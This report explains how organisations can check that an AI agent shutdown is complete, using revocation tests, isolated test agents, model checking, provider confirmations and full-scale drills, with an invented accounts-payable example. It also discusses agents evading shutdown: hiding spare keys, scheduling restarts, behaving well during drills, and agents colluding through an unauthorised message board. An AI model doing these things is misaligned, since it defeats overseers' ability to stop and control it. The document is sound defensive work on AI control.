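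One way to test containment is to use an attacker that adapts. OpenAI says that teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the live internet, escape their security boundaries and contact agents they should be isolated from. This is more realistic than repeating a fixed list of attempts, but the results depend on how capable the attacking models are and how hard they try, so a more capable model might find a route they missed.

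Many shutdowns won't involve an agent that tries to evade them. If the accounts-payable agent has misread an invoice, it has no reason to look for a way around the shutdown, and it makes sense to concentrate on the failures most likely to happen by accident. But if the operator orders a shutdown because nobody can explain the agent's behaviour, the operator may not know whether the agent has made a mistake or will try to evade the shutdown.

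## Which checks can test the later steps without a full shutdown?

The accounts-payable firm can test whether the ledger rejects revoked tokens while its agent keeps paying invoices. It can create a spare token, revoke it and then try to use it. Similar partial tests exist for most of the later steps. Any of them can pass when the real step would fail, so the firm needs to know what each one leaves out.

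### Separating the shutdown from the check

In November 2026, Lu, a researcher at the Australian science agency CSIRO, published a design that separates carrying out a shutdown from checking it. The design is for evaluations of advanced AI. Testers in these evaluations sometimes relax safeguards to see what an agent will do, so they need a reliable way to end everything the agent starts.

Lu's "coordinated shutdown" relies on protected records of the tasks each agent starts or delegates. When a run meets a stopping condition, a shutdown controller uses the records to find the related work, cancels running and pending tasks, disables schedules and revokes access. It also disables saved instructions and settings that could restart the work. If another agent has already acted on those instructions, its work may have to stop too. The shutdown includes agents that help run the evaluation, because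 they can also behave unsafely.

An independent verifier then checks for running processes, pending tasks and remaining permissions. It can run its own tests as well as read the records. Because the shutdown software can't alter the verifier's criteria or evidence, a faulty controller can't mark its own work as complete. The verifier records what it checked, what it found and what it could not determine. In an emergency, verification happens after the stop and never delays it. People use the findings to decide whether testing can resume, and review any saved state that the new run would reuse.

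Lu argues that such a verifier can be fairly simple, because checking whether a process is still running is easier than doing the task the process was working on. A conventional program could therefore check on a very capable agent. Lu adds that not every safety property is this easy to check. For example, finding a spare key that an agent has hidden could be much harder than listing processes.

Lu proposes a design but reports no experiment, so nobody knows how often such a verifier would catch an incomplete shutdown. The design also works only on activity that the evaluator still controls. A verifier at the accounts-payable firm could inspect the firm's cloud account but not the vendor's processes or the payment provider's queue. The firm has to get the same assurance from smaller checks, some of which need another company's help.

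### Revoking a test credential

For revocation, the most direct partial test uses a credential created for the purpose:

1. The identity team creates a credential of the same type as the agent's, from the same issuer.
2. A tester uses it at every service that should accept it and confirms that each one does.
3. The identity team revokes it with the control it would use in an emergency.
4. The tester keeps trying it at every service until each has refused it for several minutes.
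5. Throughout, the tester sends the same requests with a second credential that nobody has revoked.

The tester uses the test token before revoking it because some services cache approvals. A service that has never received the test token has no cached approval for it, so it might reject that token as soon as it is revoked but still accept the agent's revoked token. The second credential shows whether the service is working. If the service rejects both, the cause is an outage or a badly formed request, so the rejection is not evidence of revocation.

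Checking step 4 takes time because a deleted key can keep working. Leon (2026), in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, reports ten trials by the security company Aikido. In each, the researchers created a key for Google's services, deleted it and sent three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes. The deleted keys kept working for about 8 to 23 minutes, with a median of about 16. Google stated in its deletion dialog that a deleted key "can no longer be used to make API requests".

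The share of requests that succeeded varied widely between trials. One minute after deletion, it was 79 per cent in one trial and 5 per cent in another. The researchers then ran five more trials from machines in three Google regions at once. In one of these, 82 per cent of requests from the eastern United States succeeded in the first minute, compared with 60 per cent from Europe and 32 per cent from South-East Asia.

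Aikido sells security products and benefits from alarming findings, but its method is simple enough for others to repeat. Google closed the report without a fix, then reopened it on 22 May 2026 as a top-priority bug, so the delay may have changed since.

The delay also depended on the type of credential. Google's service account keys stopped working about 5 seconds after deletion, while a newer type of key for its Gemini models took about a minute. A firm that tested revocation with a service account key could badly underestimate how long an ordinary Google API key keeps working after deletion.

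Revoking a test credential checks whether the issuer's control works, whether the revocation reaches each service, and whether the service then refuses the credential. The result may not apply to the agent's real credential, even if both are the same type. The agent may have used its token to start a longer session or create other tokens. The identity team may also be able to revoke the test credential only because one of its members created it, and have no permission to revoke the agent's identity. That missing permission is easier to catch if the test identity is created in the same way as the agent's and has the same owner.

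Test credentials carry a small risk. AWS's *AGENTSEC09-BP04 Establish scoped and controlled testing environments for agent security assessments* warns that shared or long-lived ones can leak through logs and reports. It recommends keeping test credentials in a vault and replacing them after each round of testing.

### Why a refusal counts for more than a message

A "revoked" status on the operator's dashboard may reflect only the issuer's records, or that a revocation order was sent. The ledger decides whether the token still works, so a refusal there is evidence that the token has stopped working.

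Liu and colleagues compared three rules for declaring a revocation complete. They used eight cases, only one of which was truly complete:

- A rule that relied on a receiver having stored the notice wrongly passed all seven incomplete cases.
- A rule that waited for every gateway to confirm that it had installed the refusal wrongly passed five. In three of these, the records already showed a violation.
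- A rule that also required a full record of refused calls, with no effects, over a set period made no mistakes.

The researchers designed the cases to test the last rule, so its perfect score isn't surprising. The five errors are more informative because they show that even confirmation from every gateway may not be enough.

The evidence that a credential no longer works can be graded roughly as follows, from weakest to strongest:

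| Evidence | What it supports | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's dashboard shows "revoked" | Someone sent the order | The issuer may have rejected it |
| The issuer lists the credential as revoked | The issuer recorded the revocation | Services that check tokens locally may still accept it |
| The service confirms that it has installed the refusal | The revocation arrived | One server may have missed it, or an old session may continue |
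| The service refuses the credential, which worked before | That route was closed at that moment | Other servers, sessions and routes may be open |
| Every known route refuses it for a set period, and separate records show no effect | Access ended on those routes during that period | There may be unlisted routes or later changes |

The separate records in the last row matter because an action can take effect even when the caller gets an error. For example, a payment service might accept a payment but lose the connection before confirming it. Liu and colleagues therefore counted the files and database rows their test calls had created instead of relying on the gateways' replies.

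A single refused request can't test every route, or even every server behind one address. If each request reaches a server at random, the earlier formula for repeated passes gives the chance that all requests are refused while some servers still accept them. In Leon's trial where 5 per cent of requests were accepted after a minute, that chance would have been 95 per cent for one request and 36 per cent for 20. Bringing it below 5 per cent takes 59 requests, or 12 to 20 seconds of testing at Leon's rate. But requests from one machine may keep going to the same few servers, so the tester should also send them from several places.

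If the firm can address each gateway separately, it should try the revoked credential on all of them. In Liu and colleagues' main experiment, four of eight gateways still accepted the revoked credential. A tester who tried one gateway at random would have had an even chance of missing the fault, and one who tried four would almost certainly have found it. But if only one gateway had been out of date, a tester who tried four would have missed it half the time.

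### Isolating a test agent

A test agent gives the firm something realistic to cut off. AWS advises giving such an agent its own memory, tools and permission limits, in an environment that copies the real one's design and data flows. Its guidance is about simulated attacks on agents and doesn't discuss shutdown, but a shutdown test involves the same trade-off. The copy has to be similar enough to the real system for the results to apply to it, but separate enough that a failure does no damage.

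The firm could place a test agent on the same part of its network as the real one. The test agent would open a connection to the ledger, schedule a job and send the vendor an invoice to match. The operator would then suspend the test agent's account and close its network routes, and a tester would check whether the open connection drops and new attempts to connect fail. This tests the firm's isolation controls and, if the vendor takes part, the cancellation of delegated work.

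The test assumes that the test agent has the same routes as the real one. If a developer gave the real agent an extra route to fix an urgent problem, isolating the test agent would not reveal it. The test agent may also be easier to cut off because it has its own account. The real agent might share a machine with the payroll software, and the operator might hesitate to isolate that machine.

AWS suggests replacing outside services with mock versions where testers don't need the real ones. That is sensible for many security tests, but it defeats much of the purpose of a shutdown test, because a mock payment service written by the firm will cancel payments the way the firm expects, while the real provider may not.

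The test agent also has to attempt something after the cut, or the test has the same weakness as halting an idle agent. Zhu and Wang guarded against this in their late-action trials by failing any trial in which the action arrived before the worker program had acknowledged the order to cancel. Live agents are less dependable about making such attempts. Liu and colleagues ran one 20 times with revocation working properly. In three runs it made no further calls, so those runs gave no evidence that the gateways would refuse. In the other 17 it made only 31 calls in total, and the gateways refused them all. A simple script that keeps trying known routes will usually produce more evidence, although a live agent may try a route that the script leaves out.

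### Simulating a policy change

A policy simulation evaluates a proposed access rule against sample requests without putting the rule into force. Before any emergency, the identity team could write the rule that would deny the agent everything and simulate three requests:

- The agent reads the ledger with its current token.
- The agent reads the ledger with a token issued after the rule takes effect.
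- A reporting program that shares the agent's role reads the ledger.

The rule should refuse the agent's two requests and permit the reporting program's request. A rule that covers only existing tokens would wrongly permit the agent's second request, and one that blocks the whole role would wrongly refuse the reporting program's. The team can find both mistakes without interrupting anyone.

A simulation tests only the logic of the rule. Its result applies to the live service only if the simulator has every policy the live service applies and the live service receives the new one. Liu and colleagues tested a case in which the second condition was not met, using OPA, an open-source program that decides whether to allow requests according to written policies. When both of their policy engines had received the refusal policy, all 225 test calls failed. When they cut one engine's update path,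 that engine allowed all 112 file operations, and every one took effect. The other engine refused its 113 database operations. A simulation of the new policy would have shown all 225 calls being refused in both cases.

Simulation also can't help with a credential that the policy doesn't govern. The payment provider decides whether to accept the payment key, so a rule in the firm's own system has no effect on anyone who uses that key from elsewhere.

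### Comparing the inventory with issuers' records

One test is to check the firm's list of credentials. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), an agent's registration should record its identifier, owner, credential issuer and permitted tools, along with details such as its memory stores, its right to create sub-agents and the point at which a person must approve its actions.

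Suppose the firm's inventory lists 20 credentials and the issuers' records list 18, with 15 on both. The three only in the issuers' records are the most urgent, because the firm would not have revoked them in a shutdown. The five only in the inventory may have expired or come from an issuer that nobody asked for records.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many credentials both lists have missed. If the lists were independent, the total would be about 20 × 18 ÷ 15, or 24. The two lists contain 23 credentials between them, so about one would be missing. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. The estimate is probably too low here, because a key that a developer created under a personal account is likely to be missing from both lists.

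A firm can also test its removal process without touching a live system. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* recommends removing a retired agent's identifier from every access list, so the firm can search those lists for agents it retired last year. If it finds one, the process has failed at least once.

This method exercises no control. A firm could have a perfect inventory and still be unable to revoke anything on it.

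### Analysing the design mathematically

Some failures depend on the order of events, and a test may never produce the bad order. A model checker is a program that looks for such orders in a simplified description of the system. *AgentRFC* (2026) describes how this works with TLA+, a language for writing these descriptions. The engineer specifies the starting state, the steps that can follow and an invariant, which is a condition that must hold in every reachable state. The checker explores every reachable state of a small version of the system. If a state breaks the invariant, the checker prints the sequence of steps that led to it.

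The identity team could describe three possible steps: it ends the agent's sessions, it blocks new ones, and a restarted agent logs in if nothing blocks it. The invariant would be that the agent has no working session once the team has finished both of its steps. The checker would find the ordering mistake described earlier:

1. The team ends the agent's sessions.
2. The restarted agent logs in and gets a new session.
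3. The team blocks new sessions.

The team has finished, but the agent still has access. If the team blocks new sessions before ending the old ones, the invariant holds. *AgentRFC* replays sequences like this against a live implementation, and the firm could do the same with a test identity. *AgentRFC* also checks its 11 invariants separately, because the checker would otherwise stop at the first violation and might miss any others.

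Formal analysis tests a model of the system, so it assumes that the model is right. If the team leaves the agent's long-term key out of the model, the checker can't find a way in that uses the key. Khan took unusual care to check that the model of the external gate described earlier matched the gate itself. After the checker explored up to 75 million states of the model, Khan compared the model with the gate's real code over 12 million operations and found no differences. Khan presents this as evidence, but not proof, that the code follows the model.

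An invariant can also hold only because the situation it covers never arises. For example, "Nothing happens after the firm declares the shutdown complete" is true of a system in which the firm can never make that declaration. The analysis must therefore include a separate check that the shutdown can finish.

### Signed confirmation from another company

The firm may have to rely on a statement from the company that runs a system if it can't inspect that system itself. A valid digital signature shows who made the statement and that nobody has altered it, but Zhu and Wang stress that it proves nothing more. If the payment provider's staff look at the wrong account and sign a statement that no payments remain, the false statement will still have a valid signature.

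The contents of the report therefore matter more than the signature. Zhu and Wang would require each provider to state which shutdown its report concerns, which systems it covers, when it began refusing the old authority, what it had accepted before then and what it couldn't determine. All the evidence has to predate the signature. For the payment batch, a report containing only "shutdown confirmed" would be nearly useless. A list of every payment identifier, with a final status and time for each, would let the firm compare the report with its own records.

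The firm can test a provider's confirmations before it needs them. It can schedule a small payment to another of its own accounts, ask the provider to cancel the payment and disable a test key, and then compare the signed reply with what happens. If the key still works ten minutes after the stated time, the firm knows that the provider's confirmations can be wrong. A good result is useful only if the provider would handle a real request in the same way. It might not be able to, because a large batch of payments might already be in a different system by the time the firm asks.

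Two studies have tested whether software can check this sort of evidence. *VERA* used signed records to work out which agents should lose authority when one delegation ends. It ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, and all 500 resulting proofs passed verification. In all 320 cases where a shared agent still had another valid authorisation, the agent kept its authority, whereas a rule that cut off everything below the ended delegation would have stopped it. Because the runs were repeated, the results are closer to 25 independent cases than to 500. The proofs establish only which agents *should* lose access, so someone still has to check that the services refuse them.

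Zhu and Wang wrote a separate program to check the records of their shutdown trials, and it agreed with the expected result in all 17 cases. They then altered records to make 44 false ones and recalculated the checksums to match. The checker rejected every one because the events no longer made sense together. Everything ran locally, with no outside provider. The results suggest that a checker can catch a contradictory report, but it could miss a provider's honest mistake if the report is consistent.

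### The checks applied to the example

The table shows how the accounts-payable firm might combine these methods.

| Step | Partial check | Evidence of a pass | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel the vendor's tasks | Test agent sends a marked invoice, and the vendor ends the task on request | Final status from the vendor, and no result arrives later | Real tasks that the firm has no record of |
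| Withdraw the payment batch | Firm schedules a small payment between its own accounts and withdraws it | Provider's signed status, and no movement on either bank statement | A large batch, or a request after the provider's deadline |
| Revoke the ledger token | Identity team revokes a test token that the ledger had accepted | Ledger refuses it repeatedly and still accepts a second token | Sessions started with the agent's own token |
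| Block new tokens | Test agent tries to log in after the block | Issuer refuses, and no new token appears in its records | Whether the team has the same power over the real agent's identity |
| Disable the payment key | Provider disables a second live key on request | Payment service refuses it from several locations | Other ways of submitting payments, such as uploading a file |
| Close the firm's network routes | Operator isolates a test agent that has a connection open | The connection drops and new attempts fail | Routes that only the real agent has |
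| Confirm the end state | Verifier compares task, credential and connection records with the inventory | Every item has a final status from the system that hosts it | Anything missing from the inventory |

None of these checks interrupts the real agent, but several create work for the vendor and the provider, so the firm may need to write them into its contracts. The firm should also decide in advance how to tell test payments from real ones, because a test that confuses the accounts department could do more harm than the fault it was meant to find.

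### Checking the hand-offs

Like the circuit tests at nuclear plants, these checks have to overlap, so each one should start from what the previous team actually produced. For the vendor's tasks, the sequence might be:

1. The test agent sends the vendor a marked invoice, and the firm's task record stores its identifier.
2. The operator exports the list of open tasks and sends it to the vendor through the emergency channel.
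3. The vendor cancels the tasks on that list and returns a final status for each.
4. The verifier compares the vendor's reply with the original task record.

A tester in a hurry might phone the vendor and read out the task's identifier. The vendor would cancel the task, and the check would pass without testing the export. If the export cuts off long identifiers, the firm would then find out only in an emergency, when the vendor's software fails to recognise them.

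The verifier also has to match individual tasks, because totals can agree by accident. If the firm's records show 40 tasks sent and the vendor accounts for 40, the vendor may still have listed one task twice and missed another. Zhu and Wang give every transfer between systems its own identity so that a duplicate can't cancel out a loss.

A similar sequence for the ledger token would start with the operator's order to the identity team and end with the ledger rejecting the token. It would take a drill to check whether the right person reads that order at nine in the evening.

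### When an earlier result goes stale

A passing check applies only to the configuration the firm tested. Some changes to an agent are easy to miss because nobody installs new software. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that is approved to read a calendar and later gains access to email, files or payments. A tool's provider can also widen what the agent can do by changing the tool's description. The paper recommends a new approval whenever an agent gains a tool, a tool's interface changes or the agent delegates to a sub-agent. The firm could repeat its checks after any of these events.

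| Change | Results that may no longer hold |
|---|---|
| The agent gains a tool or an account | Inventory comparison, list of services for the test credential, network isolation |
| The issuer changes the type or lifetime of its tokens | Revocation test and its timing |
| The ledger begins to cache approvals or check tokens locally | Revocation test at the ledger |
| Someone edits the emergency account's permissions | Every check that relies on that account |
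| The vendor moves its servers or hires a subcontractor | Task cancellation, signed confirmations, network isolation |
| The firm changes the agent's model or instructions | Inventory and delegated-task checks, if the agent now delegates differently |

The revocation result would still hold after the last of these changes, because a new model doesn't change how the ledger checks tokens. Lu hopes teams will be able to reuse evidence this way and concentrate on what is different, but says how to decide which findings can be reused is an open research question. Until there is a better answer, the firm should repeat a check if it can't explain why a change leaves the result intact.

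Software can help spot configuration changes. Zhu and Wang tie each provider's report to a digest of the configuration, a short code that changes if any part of the configuration does, so a new policy or a changed list of systems requires fresh evidence. The firm could store a digest of the agent's tools, permissions and gateway settings with each test result and compare it with the current digest every night.

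That works only for settings the firm can read, so results that depend on outside companies also need an expiry date. If the payment provider makes a relevant change about once a year, at unpredictable times, there is about a 78 per cent chance that it has made none since a check done three months ago. To keep that chance above 90 per cent, the firm would have to repeat the check about every 38 days.

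## What can a shutdown drill show?

The accounts-payable firm may know from its partial checks that the payment provider can disable a key on request. It may still not know who at the provider would read that request in the evening, or how long that person would take to act. To find out, the firm needs a drill, in which the responsible people carry out some or all of the shutdown.

### Three kinds of drill

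NIST's *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006) distinguishes exercises, in which people rehearse a plan, from tests, which measure whether the systems work.

The simplest exercise is a tabletop, in which people talk through an emergency, usually for two to eight hours. A facilitator describes the situation and asks what each person would do. At the accounts-payable firm, this might show that the operator and the finance director each expect the other to phone the payment provider, but it wouldn't show how long the call takes, because nobody makes it.

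In a functional exercise, staff carry out their duties in a simulated environment, for a few hours to several days. Controllers send them prepared messages, such as a report that the vendor's desk isn't answering, and data collectors record what they do. Other staff, called simulators, can play outside organisations. This lets the firm practise its own part, but if a colleague plays the payment provider, the exercise doesn't show how the real provider would respond.

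Grance and colleagues call a functional exercise "full-scale" when it covers the whole plan, even if it is a simulation. In a full-scale shutdown drill, the responsible people must also use the real controls, on either the live agent or a close duplicate, which makes the drill both an exercise and a test. The drill also extends beyond a single organisation, whereas their NIST guide covers only events within one.

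| Kind of drill | What it can support about authority | What it can support about timing | What it can support about technical effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion | Whether people agree on who may order and carry out each step | Estimates only | Nothing |
| Functional drill on selected steps | Whether the named people answer and accept the order | How long those steps take | Only the effect of controls that staff really use |
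| Full-scale drill on a duplicate | Whether every organisation acts on the order | How long the whole sequence takes in the drill's conditions | Whether the duplicate loses access |
| Full-scale drill on the live agent | The same, and whether people are willing to interrupt real work | How long the whole sequence takes in the drill's conditions | Whether the real agent loses access that day |

Grance and colleagues advise holding tabletop exercises before functional ones. Senior managers and operational staff should first hold separate tabletops, then a joint one. The joint session is particularly useful for an agent shutdown, because deciding whether to stop the agents can take longer than stopping them, as it did at OpenAI in September.

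### Exercises for AI incidents

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has held two tabletop exercises on AI security incidents with companies, federal bodies and international partners. Both were discussions, so neither tested an actual revocation. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* says the exercises aimed to find ways to share information, examine how companies respond to a multi-stage incident, and identify weaknesses in response plans. SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise* reports that the first lasted four hours and simulated a cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system. In the second, AI companies and critical infrastructure operators tried out a draft playbook for working together.

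*AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) describes a narrower discussion exercise, a 60-minute role-play from the investment firm In-Q-Tel about a fictional AI system that goes wrong. It also recommends preparing a short-term containment plan for every AI system before deployment, since understanding the cause of a failure can take weeks. The accounts-payable firm's plan would have to include how to pay suppliers during those weeks. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on a much broader exercise, run in four sessions, in which participants played senior US security officials and recommended a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Such sessions can show how officials would weigh a stop order, but not whether anyone could carry it out.

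The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) proposes two criteria for evaluating how well an organisation responds to AI incidents. Observability is how well people can see what an AI system is doing, and controllability is how well they can limit its effects. In the invoice example, a payment batch that the firm can see but can no longer withdraw is observable but not controllable, and the vendor's sub-agent may be neither.

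Nimura (2026), in *AI-IRS*, proposes recreating real incidents and checking whether the AI system is ready for people to detect, analyse, contain and recover from them. Nimura also lists the organisation's readiness but does not describe how to evaluate it.

Neither document reports a test of revocation. The approach book illustrates its method with invented cases, such as a planning agent that follows instructions hidden in a report and orders a shipment at night. In one version, the goods leave before staff notice. In the other, software blocks the order and isolates only the faulty process. This differs from a full shutdown because the institute wants to keep unaffected parts running. A firm could do well by that standard while most of the agent's credentials still worked.

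### The stand-down drill

An article that Homeland Security Newswire carried in autumn 2026 proposes a "stand-down drill" for AI agents. An organisation tells an agent to stop, then checks that the agent has stopped all activity and can no longer access systems. The article recommends giving agents no system access until the organisation is sure they will stop, especially in national security and critical infrastructure.

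The drill must also include agents working together. The article cites an investigation by Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit that tests AI systems, into the Hugging Face attack. Roughly 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Testing 1,200 agents one at a time would leave all 719,400 possible pairs untested. Stopping the whole group at once and looking for any remaining activity is more practical. In a smaller system, the drill might show that one agent picks up another's unfinished tasks or has a copy of the other's token.

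Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, describes a similar drill for broadband companies in more detail. An employee asks a test agent to make several harmless changes, including a vendor notice and an account update that wait in queues. Someone withdraws the agent's permission halfway through. The company then checks independently whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials became invalid, the delegated tasks ended and the logs recorded all of this. Tsipursky would let a company expand an agent's permissions only after the drill succeeds, and suggests that an outside evaluator confirm the result.

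Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* adds the condition that operators in defence programmes must be able to continue essential work without the AI. This condition is useful for the accounts-payable firm too, because managers may hesitate to stop the agent if nobody there remembers how to pay a supplier by hand. All three articles argue for drills and offer methods, but none gives evidence of how often agent systems would pass.

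### What Google's drills have revealed

Large software companies have much more experience rehearsing failures. Google began its Disaster Recovery Testing programme (DiRT) in 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. Its engineers deliberately cause failures to see what else breaks, a method called fault injection. *Weathering the Unexpected* describes DiRT as an annual, company-wide event that lasts several days.

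*Google Vs. Zombies* (Claburn, 2013), an article in Network Computing, describes an exercise that simulated an earthquake near Google's headquarters and took down a data centre. Some of the internal systems running there turned out to lack adequate backups. Some engineers had arranged for their systems to switch over to workstations in the Mountain View offices, but the simulated earthquake also caused authentication to fail, so nobody could reach those workstations.

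The accounts-payable firm could look for the same weakness by switching off its usual login service during a drill and asking the identity team to revoke a test token. Meta (2022) describes the underlying trade-off, which is that shared infrastructure solves common problems once for every team but can affect a lot of other software when it fails.

*Failure Is Not an Option* (2015), a set of workshop notes, describes another DiRT exercise, which took Google's source code version control system offline at 6 p.m. Under the rules listed in the notes, real emergencies take priority over simulated ones, staff label their messages clearly, and no external user may be affected. An exercise succeeds when it finds a weakness, so if everything goes smoothly, the organisers should probably reconsider their design.

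That rule is useful, but it makes the results hard to use as evidence of reliability. An organiser who keeps making drills harder will keep finding failures even as the system improves, while an organiser whose bonus depends on passes may make them easier. To track progress, a firm should therefore repeat one fixed scenario as well as trying new ones.

These accounts are good evidence that drills can reveal hidden dependencies, but much weaker evidence that drills improve real responses. They describe the faults that exercises found, but don't compare how well the same staff handled later emergencies with and without practice. Google had been running exercises for six years when Hurricane Sandy struck in 2012, yet its programme manager, Kripa Krishnan, told Claburn that the storm "corrected a lot of our assumptions".

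Comparing firms that hold drills with firms that don't would be difficult because emergencies are rare. Suppose drills cut the share of emergencies that end in an incomplete shutdown from 50 to 25 per cent. Researchers would need about 58 emergencies in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The firms that hold drills may also be better run in other ways, which could account for some of the difference.

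A fast response to a real incident doesn't prove that practice helped, either. Eurasia Review reports that the UK's AI Security Institute detected unusual data transfers from an AI evaluation on 28 July 2026, then ended the runs and isolated the relevant machines within an hour. That same month, OpenAI took about five and a half hours to begin stopping its runs. Practice could explain the difference, but so could a clearer warning or a smaller system.

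Even without such a study, drills can replace guesses with measurements. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, asks companies how long it would take to replace every credential and when they last did it "for real rather than on paper".

### A drill for the accounts-payable agent

Suppose the firm, the vendor and the payment provider agree to a full-scale drill on a duplicate system. The shutdown order will come at 4.40 p.m. on a weekday, 20 minutes before the vendor's support desk closes.

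The drill starts with two agents that share a queue of invoices, so either can continue the other's work. The identity team has set up their identities in the usual way and given them one-hour tokens for the ledger and the document archive. They share a live payment key that can move money only between two of the firm's own accounts. When the shutdown order comes, one agent is in the middle of a tool call. The vendor's sub-agent has 12 marked invoices to match and another matching job scheduled for 2 a.m. The provider has five £1 payments due at 11 p.m.

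The drill's director, one observer at each company and the managers who approved the drill know its exact time. The staff on duty know only that a drill will take place that month. Every order includes the word "drill" and the identifiers of the drill agents, so that nobody freezes the firm's real payments by mistake.

The director ends the drill if a real emergency occurs at any of the three companies, as Grance and colleagues recommend. The director also ends it if the drill affects a real payment or the procurement department's work. The observers then withdraw the test payments and disable the drill credentials, using a list they prepared beforehand. The drill fails if it disrupted real work, and has no result if an unrelated emergency interrupted it.

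From 4.40 p.m. until noon the next day, a tester's script tries to regain access by using both agents' ledger and archive tokens every minute from two locations. It also tries to log in as each agent, submit a £1 payment with the key and send the sub-agent a new invoice in the agents' name. For comparison, it makes the same requests with credentials that should still work.

A drill passes only if every step finishes within its time limit and no credential works after its limit. Each task must also have a final status from the system that hosts it, and the operator must not declare the shutdown complete too early. A missing answer counts as a failure.

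The invented results could look like this:

| Step | Who acts | Time limit | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt both agents | Operator | 4.42 p.m. | Both stop at 4.41, and the running tool has no later effect | Pass |
| Block new tokens | Identity team | 4.50 p.m. | Block takes effect at 4.48, and later logins fail | Pass |
| End access to the ledger and archive | Nobody; the tokens expire | 5.50 p.m. | Both services refuse the tokens from 5.35 | Pass |
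| Hold the five payments | Payment provider | 5.10 p.m. | Provider holds them at 5.05 | Pass |
| Disable the payment key | Payment provider | 5.40 p.m. | Key still works at 6.20; provider disables it at 6.25 | Fail |
| End the delegated tasks | Software vendor | 5.10 p.m. | Desk acknowledges the order at 4.56 and closes at 5; the scheduled job runs at 2 a.m.; vendor ends the remaining tasks at 9.12 a.m. | Fail |
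| Confirm the end state | Operator | 6.40 p.m. | Operator declares the shutdown complete at 6.30 | Fail |

The halt took one minute, but full shutdown took 16 hours and 32 minutes. A halt test would have recorded only the first figure.

Both the provider and the vendor could have passed the partial checks in advance. The provider's software can disable a key, but the clerk on duty had permission only to hold payments, and the supervisor arrived at six. The vendor's software can cancel tasks, but the person at the desk acknowledged the order and left it for the morning. The operator then mistook the acknowledgement for a completed cancellation.

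These failures have different remedies. The provider could let the clerk disable a key. The vendor could provide night cover or give the firm its own control for cancelling tasks. The operator's checklist could require a final status for every task before anyone declares the shutdown complete. The firm could test each change in a short functional drill before repeating the whole sequence.

Even a pass would have been only one trial. By the earlier formula, 20 passes in a row would leave a 95 per cent upper bound of about 14 per cent on the failure rate. Running 20 drills at two a year would take ten years, and most of the staff and software would probably change in that time. The firm will learn more from the faults and delays a drill reveals than from the pass rate.

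### Objections to drills

A live drill stops the agent from paying suppliers, and a mistake could disable the wrong key, which is a good reason to use duplicates for most drills. But shutting down the real agent causes little disruption just before it starts work or when the firm retires it. At both times, the firm could use the emergency procedure with the usual people and time limits. The retirement drill is likely to be more informative, because an agent that has worked for two years has had more time to accumulate forgotten keys and scheduled jobs.

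Another objection is that staff prepare for drills they know about. The vendor might keep someone at the desk until six on the day of the drill, then go back to closing at five. Passing an announced drill is therefore weak evidence about timing. A failure is more convincing, because a vendor that can't end the tasks after a week's notice is unlikely to manage it without warning.

Keeping the time of a drill secret makes the result more realistic, but someone who expects a drill that month might ignore a real order. The firm can reduce this risk by labelling every drill order and telling staff to treat any order without the label as real. But responders who see the label know that no real money is at stake, so they may act more slowly than in an emergency or be more willing to press the button.

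Duplicates also differ from live systems, as test agents do in partial checks. In the example, the provider might have a special process for restricted keys. The firm can compare the duplicate with the real agent before each drill and record the differences as exceptions, but it will miss some, so it still needs an occasional live drill.

The hardest objection is that a capable agent may recognise a drill and behave well until a real shutdown. How much this matters depends on what the drill is meant to show. If the ledger rejects a token no matter who presents it, that result doesn't depend on what the agent believes. But if the firm concludes from the drill that its agent doesn't hide keys or schedule restarts, it is relying on behaviour that could change outside the drill.

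A separate team can play the part of an uncooperative agent instead. Before the drill, the team could hide ten items in the duplicate system, such as a spare key, a scheduled restart and a copy of a token on another machine. If the responders find eight, the firm knows of two gaps in its search. It can't assume they would find 80 per cent of what a real agent hid, because the agent might choose places nobody on the team had considered. An agent might also learn from the drill, so the firm should keep the plan and the results where its agents can't read them.

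Even a demanding shutdown drill can't show what would happen with a much more capable agent. Axios reports that researchers don't yet know whether people can stop a system designed to evade them. Until they know, a firm has reason to limit an agent's access, even if its drills go well.
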